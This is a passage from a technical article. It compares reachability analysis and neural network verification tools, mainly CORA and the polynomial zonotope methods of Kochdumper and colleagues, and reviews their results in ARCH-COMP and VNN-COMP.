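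On a model of a vibrating beam with 2,000 variables, JuliaReach was faster when the load was uncertain but constant (3.74 seconds against CORA's 37.27), and CORA was faster when the load could change at any time (67.79 seconds against JuliaReach's 869). CORA ran one fully automated algorithm on systems with up to 1,000 variables in the random problem and a newer one on the larger systems. The times reflect CORA's automation as a whole, so we can't tell from them how much of the performance is due to Kochdumper.

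The nonlinear category had five tools and seven problems in 2025, according to Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. A sixth tool joined in 2026, and the problems stayed the same, as Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe. CORA was the only tool with a result for all seven problems in either year. These are the times in seconds, with the hardest instance where a problem has several:

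| Problem | CORA 2025 | CORA 2026 | JuliaReach 2026 | CORA's method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in traffic | 150 | 152 | 32 | Linearization |
| Chemical reaction | 321 | 310 | 217 | Adaptive tuning |
| Two coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 526 | 571 | 0.4 | Polynomialization with splitting |
| Enzyme model | 242 | 248 | 0.9 | Adaptive polynomialization |
| Predators and prey, circular guard | 8.8 | 9.6 | 1.6 | Linearization, nonlinear guard method |
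| Spacecraft docking | 35 | 37 | 61 | Constrained zonotopes at the guards |
| Power network | 311 | 299 | no result | Linearization with decomposition |

The spacecraft problem also appeared in the earlier experiment. CORA was the fastest tool to solve it in 2019, 2025 and 2026. Its times of 11.8, 35 and 37 seconds aren't directly comparable, because the organisers revised the problem in 2022 and the computers differed. The team now uses constrained zonotopes to compute the intersections with the guard sets, rather than the nonlinear guard method from 2020.

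That method does appear in the predator-prey problem, where the numbers of the two species move in a cycle that passes a circular guard. Some paths just touch the top of the circle and others miss it, so a tool has to follow both groups. A box around the final states had to have an area below 0.01. CORA's box in 2026 had an area of 0.0089, about 100 times as large as JuliaReach's. CORA used linearization between the crossings, which is less precise than polynomialization, so the guard method may not be the cause of the larger area. The traffic problem comes from a 2021 paper in which Kochdumper, Philipp Gassert and Althoff showed how to turn recorded or simulated traffic scenarios into verification tasks automatically.

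CORA's weakest result is on the coupled Van der Pol oscillators, a system with five variables, one of which is the uncertain coupling strength. The CORA team had to split the starting set into 13 parts and add two artificial guard sets by hand to keep the reachable set from growing out of control. Geretti and colleagues write that CORA could not finish in a reasonable time, although they also list its time of 571 seconds and the settings used. Sparse polynomial zonotopes had the advantage of proving the single-oscillator case without splitting, but CORA's entry for two oscillators lost that advantage. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds with Taylor models, which can also be non-convex, so the gap probably has more to do with the rest of the algorithm than with the shape of the sets. In 2025, the CORA team reported that it had begun developing algorithms with built-in splitting because this problem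 was still too difficult for a single run.

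## Verifying neural networks, alone and as controllers

A neural network passes numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. A common activation function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) are smooth, S-shaped alternatives.

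In *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022), Kochdumper, Schilling, Althoff and Bak describe how to enclose all the outputs that a network can produce from a given set of inputs. The paper appeared at the NASA Formal Methods conference in 2023. In open-loop verification, the user proves something about the outputs, for example that small amounts of noise never change an image classifier's answer. In closed-loop verification, the network controls a physical system, and the user proves that the system stays safe or reaches its goal. Kochdumper and his co-authors name closed-loop verification as their main application.

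A program can in principle compute the exact set of outputs of a ReLU network, because the network is linear wherever no neuron switches between zero and positive. But in the worst case this set is a union of 2^v convex sets, where v is the number of neurons, and 300 neurons would give more than 10^90 sets. Most tools therefore compute an enclosure, usually a convex one, although the exact set often isn't convex. Kochdumper and his co-authors instead use sparse polynomial zonotopes, which suit both curved sets and quadratic functions.

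### From one neuron to a whole network

The method deals with one layer at a time. For each neuron in the layer, the program does the following:

1. It applies the neuron's weights and constant to the current set, which gives all possible inputs to the activation function.
2. It computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u for these inputs.
3. It fits a quadratic function to the activation function between l and u.
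4. It bounds the difference between the two functions on that interval.
5. It applies the quadratic to the set and adds the difference as an independent generator.

The results for all the neurons together form the input set for the next layer. If a ReLU neuron's inputs are all positive or all negative, the program needs no fit, because ReLU is then linear.

If a ReLU neuron's input ranges from −1 to 1, Kochdumper and colleagues approximate ReLU with the quadratic that is zero and flat at −1 and equals ReLU at 1, which is 0.25(x + 1)². ReLU is never above this curve and is at most 0.25 below it, at x = 0, so the error band is 0.25 wide. The usual linear fit for zonotopes, 0.5x + 0.25, has a band 0.5 wide because ReLU deviates from it by up to 0.25 in both directions.

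If the input is the set {α}, the quadratic fit gives the output set 0.125 + 0.5α + 0.25α² + 0.125β, and the linear fit gives 0.25 + 0.5α + 0.25β. The quadratic fit's minimum is −0.25 and the linear fit's is −0.5, while the true minimum is 0. The algorithm doesn't benefit from this difference immediately, because exact bounds in step 2 would take too long to compute. It uses a quick formula that treats α and α² as unrelated, which gives −0.5 for the quadratic fit as well. The quadratic fit's advantage is that its output set follows the bend in ReLU more closely.

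Star sets, a convex representation that several neural network verifiers use, enclose ReLU in a triangle. For a single neuron on this interval, the triangle and the quadratic band both have an area of 0.5, which is smaller than the area of the zonotope's linear band. The difference between the quadratic enclosure and star sets appears when several neurons combine into a non-convex set.

Kochdumper and his co-authors point out that the quadratic fit also works badly on intervals that extend much further on one side of zero than the other. Between −1 and 9, the same formula gives 0.09(x + 1)², with an error band about 1.87 wide, compared with 0.9 for the linear fit. They suggest trying several fits in parallel and keeping the one with the smallest error.

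For the sigmoid and tanh, fitting the quadratic to ten sample points with least squares usually gave the best results. To bound the error, the program evaluates the difference between the activation function and the quadratic at closely spaced points. Limits on the slopes of both functions then bound how much the difference can change between two points. In the experiments, the resulting error bounds were accurate to 0.001.

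The main drawback of quadratic fits is how quickly they add generators to the set. For a network with two inputs and 50 neurons per layer, all of which need a quadratic fit, the paper's formulas give 5 dependent and 50 independent generators after the first layer, 20 and 1,625 after the second, and 230 and about 1.36 million after the third. The program therefore has to apply order reduction between layers or switch to linear fits in the later layers, which add only the error terms. Kochdumper and his co-authors left it to future research to choose automatically between linear and quadratic layers. In 2023, Ladner and Althoff published a method that refines such approximations automatically, based on how sensitive the network's outputs are to each one.

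### Networks as controllers

A digital controller reads the system's state at regular intervals and holds its output constant in between. For each interval, the program first encloses the network's possible outputs for the current set of states. It then combines the states and outputs into one set, treating the outputs as extra state variables that don't change, and uses conservative polynomialization to compute how this set develops until the next reading. At the end of the interval, it drops the extra variables and starts again.

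The computed bounds depend heavily on how the program joins the state set and the control set. Suppose the state is α, between −1 and 1, and the network returns −α with an error of up to 0.1. The control set is then {−α + 0.1β}, with β also between −1 and 1. If the system follows x′ = x + u, where u is the control value, the α terms cancel and the rate of change lies between −0.1 and 0.1. A program that treated the sets as independent would have to allow for a state of 1 together with a control value of 1.1, and would get a range from −2.1 to 2.1. With that range, the controller would seem useless, although it holds the system almost still.

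Polynomial zonotopes preserve this connection because the control set contains the same dependent factors as the state set. Kochdumper and colleagues wrote a special version of the operation that joins the sets, because the general version from 2019 discards shared factors. They attribute much of their method's speed to this. They say the rival toolbox JuliaReach loses these dependencies when it encloses Taylor models in zonotopes.

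### The experiments of 2022

Kochdumper and his co-authors first compared enclosures for small random networks with two inputs, two outputs and 50 hidden neurons. In their plots, zonotopes and star sets gave only convex enclosures, Taylor models captured some of the curvature, and polynomial zonotopes captured more.

For open-loop verification, they used ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid collisions. Each network has six layers of 50 ReLU neurons. They used quadratic fits in the first two layers and linear fits in the other four, and split the input set whenever the enclosure was too loose. They report five cases, which took between 0.16 and 0.43 seconds. Of the 13 other tools compared, nnenum, which Bak had developed, was faster in four of the five cases, with times between 0.05 and 0.08 seconds. The paper fairly describes the method as "about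 as fast as the best tool" for some problems. But the full benchmark has 186 cases, and we can't tell from these five, which they call representative, how the method would do on the rest.

The closed-loop results are much stronger. These are some of the times in seconds:

| System | Activation | Polynomial zonotopes | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | ReLU | 3 | 93 (JuliaReach) |
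| Airplane | ReLU | 7 | 29 (JuliaReach) |
| Cruise control | ReLU | 2 | 1 (JuliaReach) |
| Cruise control | tanh | 2 | 312 (POLAR) |
| B5, three variables | sigmoid | 2 | 25 (POLAR) |
| B1, two variables | tanh | 8 | 25 (POLAR) |
| B2, two variables | tanh | failed | 3 (POLAR) |

A third tool, Sherlock, took 526 seconds on the unicycle. Kochdumper and his co-authors write that their method was significantly faster than all others on all but two benchmarks. It was fastest on 15 of the 18 combinations of system and activation function. It tied on a pendulum, was a second slower on the ReLU cruise controller, and failed on B2 with tanh.

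They conclude that the approach "outperforms all other state-of-the-art methods" for systems with neural network controllers, which claims too much. They took the other tools' times from three earlier papers instead of measuring them on their own computer. They had a good reason, since each tool's developers had chosen its settings, but small differences in these times are meaningless. Hardware probably can't explain a difference as large as the factor of 31 on the unicycle. The comparison also omits NNV and RINO, which the paper lists as common tools, and includes no other tool on both the ReLU problems and the rest. The table supports a narrower conclusion, that in 2022 the method was much faster than the published times of six other tools on most of these problems.

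Kochdumper and his co-authors added the code to CORA and published a package for repeating the experiments. ARCH-COMP's category for neural network controllers offers a more recent comparison. In 2025, the category had 12 benchmarks and five tools, including CORA, JuliaReach and CROWN-Reach.

### VNN-COMP

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for open-loop verification, ranks its participants. The organisers run all the tools on rented computers of equal cost. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool has 100, then add up each tool's scaled scores. A benchmark with 12 cases therefore counts as much as one with 1,080. Since 2024, tools have earned no extra points for speed.

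CORA's results in the main track come from three reports: Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*; Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*; and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN won in all three years.

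| Year | CORA's place | CORA's score | Winner's score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 7th of 8 | 251.7 | 1,200.0 | 1,200 |
| 2025 | 4th of 7 | 987.2 | 1,566.9 | 1,600 |
| 2026 | 6th of 13 | 1,055.5 | 2,344.0 | 2,400 |

The score for 2024 is misleadingly low. CORA reported some correct answers in a slightly wrong format, and the scoring program treated them as errors. On ACAS Xu alone, it penalised 36 answers and left CORA with no points, although CORA had proved 134 properties. Brix and colleagues also published corrected results, in which CORA has 439.5 points. CORA remains in seventh place because the correction also moved another tool, NeuralSAT, from last to second.

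Between 2025 and 2026, CORA's score rose, but its share of the possible points fell from 62% to 44%. The share fell mainly because the number of benchmarks grew from 16 to 24, while CORA scored on 13 in both years.

CORA does best on small and medium-sized networks. In 2025, it received full marks on five benchmarks and solved 98% of the ACAS Xu cases. But it scored only 5.3 on CIFAR-100 and 2.9 on TinyImageNet, two benchmarks that use image classifiers with millions of parameters. Kaulen and colleagues also list a score of zero on cersyve, a benchmark about safety certificates for control systems. CORA solved 11 of its 12 cases, but the penalty for one wrong answer was larger than the points from the other 11.

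In 2026, CORA again solved 11 cases of cersyve, this time without an error, and scored 91.7. It also solved 184 of the 186 ACAS Xu cases and got full marks on two other benchmarks. It solved no cases on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet, scored 35.0 on a benchmark with image generators, and scored 26.4 on one with hidden counterexamples meant to catch unreliable verifiers. CORA had become worse at finding counterexamples on some networks. On a benchmark with networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts, it had found all 23 violations in 2025 but found none of the 17 in 2026, though it proved all 45 true properties. In a separate track for less widely supported benchmarks, CORA came last of six tools, with 158.0 points from two of the six benchmarks.

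One of the benchmarks is called "cora" because the CORA team proposed it in 2024. It consists of image classifiers with short time limits, and all the tools can enter it. CORA scored 93.5 on it in 2025, behind three other tools, and 92.1 in 2026, behind seven.

### Whose method competed

Lukas Koller, Tobias Ladner and Althoff entered CORA in the competition in 2024 and 2025, and Benedikt Kellner joined them in 2026. In 2024 they still described CORA as working "mainly using polynomial zonotopes", along with ordinary zonotopes that it processes in batches on a graphics processor. For 2025 and 2026, they describe a method based on ordinary zonotopes, which gives a convex enclosure. They cite the 2022 paper for CORA's general ability to verify networks, but the competition entry does not use that paper's quadratic fits. The scores from 2025 and 2026 therefore don't measure how good Kochdumper's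 method is.

The newer method makes up for the looser enclosures by computing many of them. If an enclosure is too loose for a proof, the program splits the input set, or splits a neuron's range into its zero and positive parts, and processes the pieces in parallel. It also uses the safety requirement to narrow down the inputs that could be unsafe.

The earlier ReLU neuron illustrates this narrowing. Suppose an output of 0.9 or more is unsafe. The linear fit gives the output as 0.25 + 0.5α + 0.25β, which can reach 0.9 only if α is at least 0.8. The program can discard all smaller inputs and compute a new enclosure for the rest. ReLU is linear between 0.8 and 1, so the second enclosure is exact and narrows the inputs to the unsafe ones, from 0.9 to 1. If the limit were 1.1, no value of α could reach it, and the first enclosure would already prove the neuron safe. This works because the output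 still contains the input's factor α. Kochdumper's extraction of subsets from reachable sets uses the same kind of link in the opposite direction.

Other groups have made faster progress in the competition. The new tool vibecheck took second place in 2026, with more than twice as many points as CORA. It comes from Doug Wehbe and Bak, Kochdumper's co-author on the 2022 paper, at Stony Brook University. Its developers say they created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, according to Ladner and colleagues. It combines many existing techniques, including zonotopes and star sets.

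Koller, Ladner and Althoff also used zonotopes to train networks, to make them more robust and easier to verify. The "cora" benchmark includes networks from this work and conventionally trained ones. With Manuel Wendl, they extended the approach to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to control a system by trial and error.
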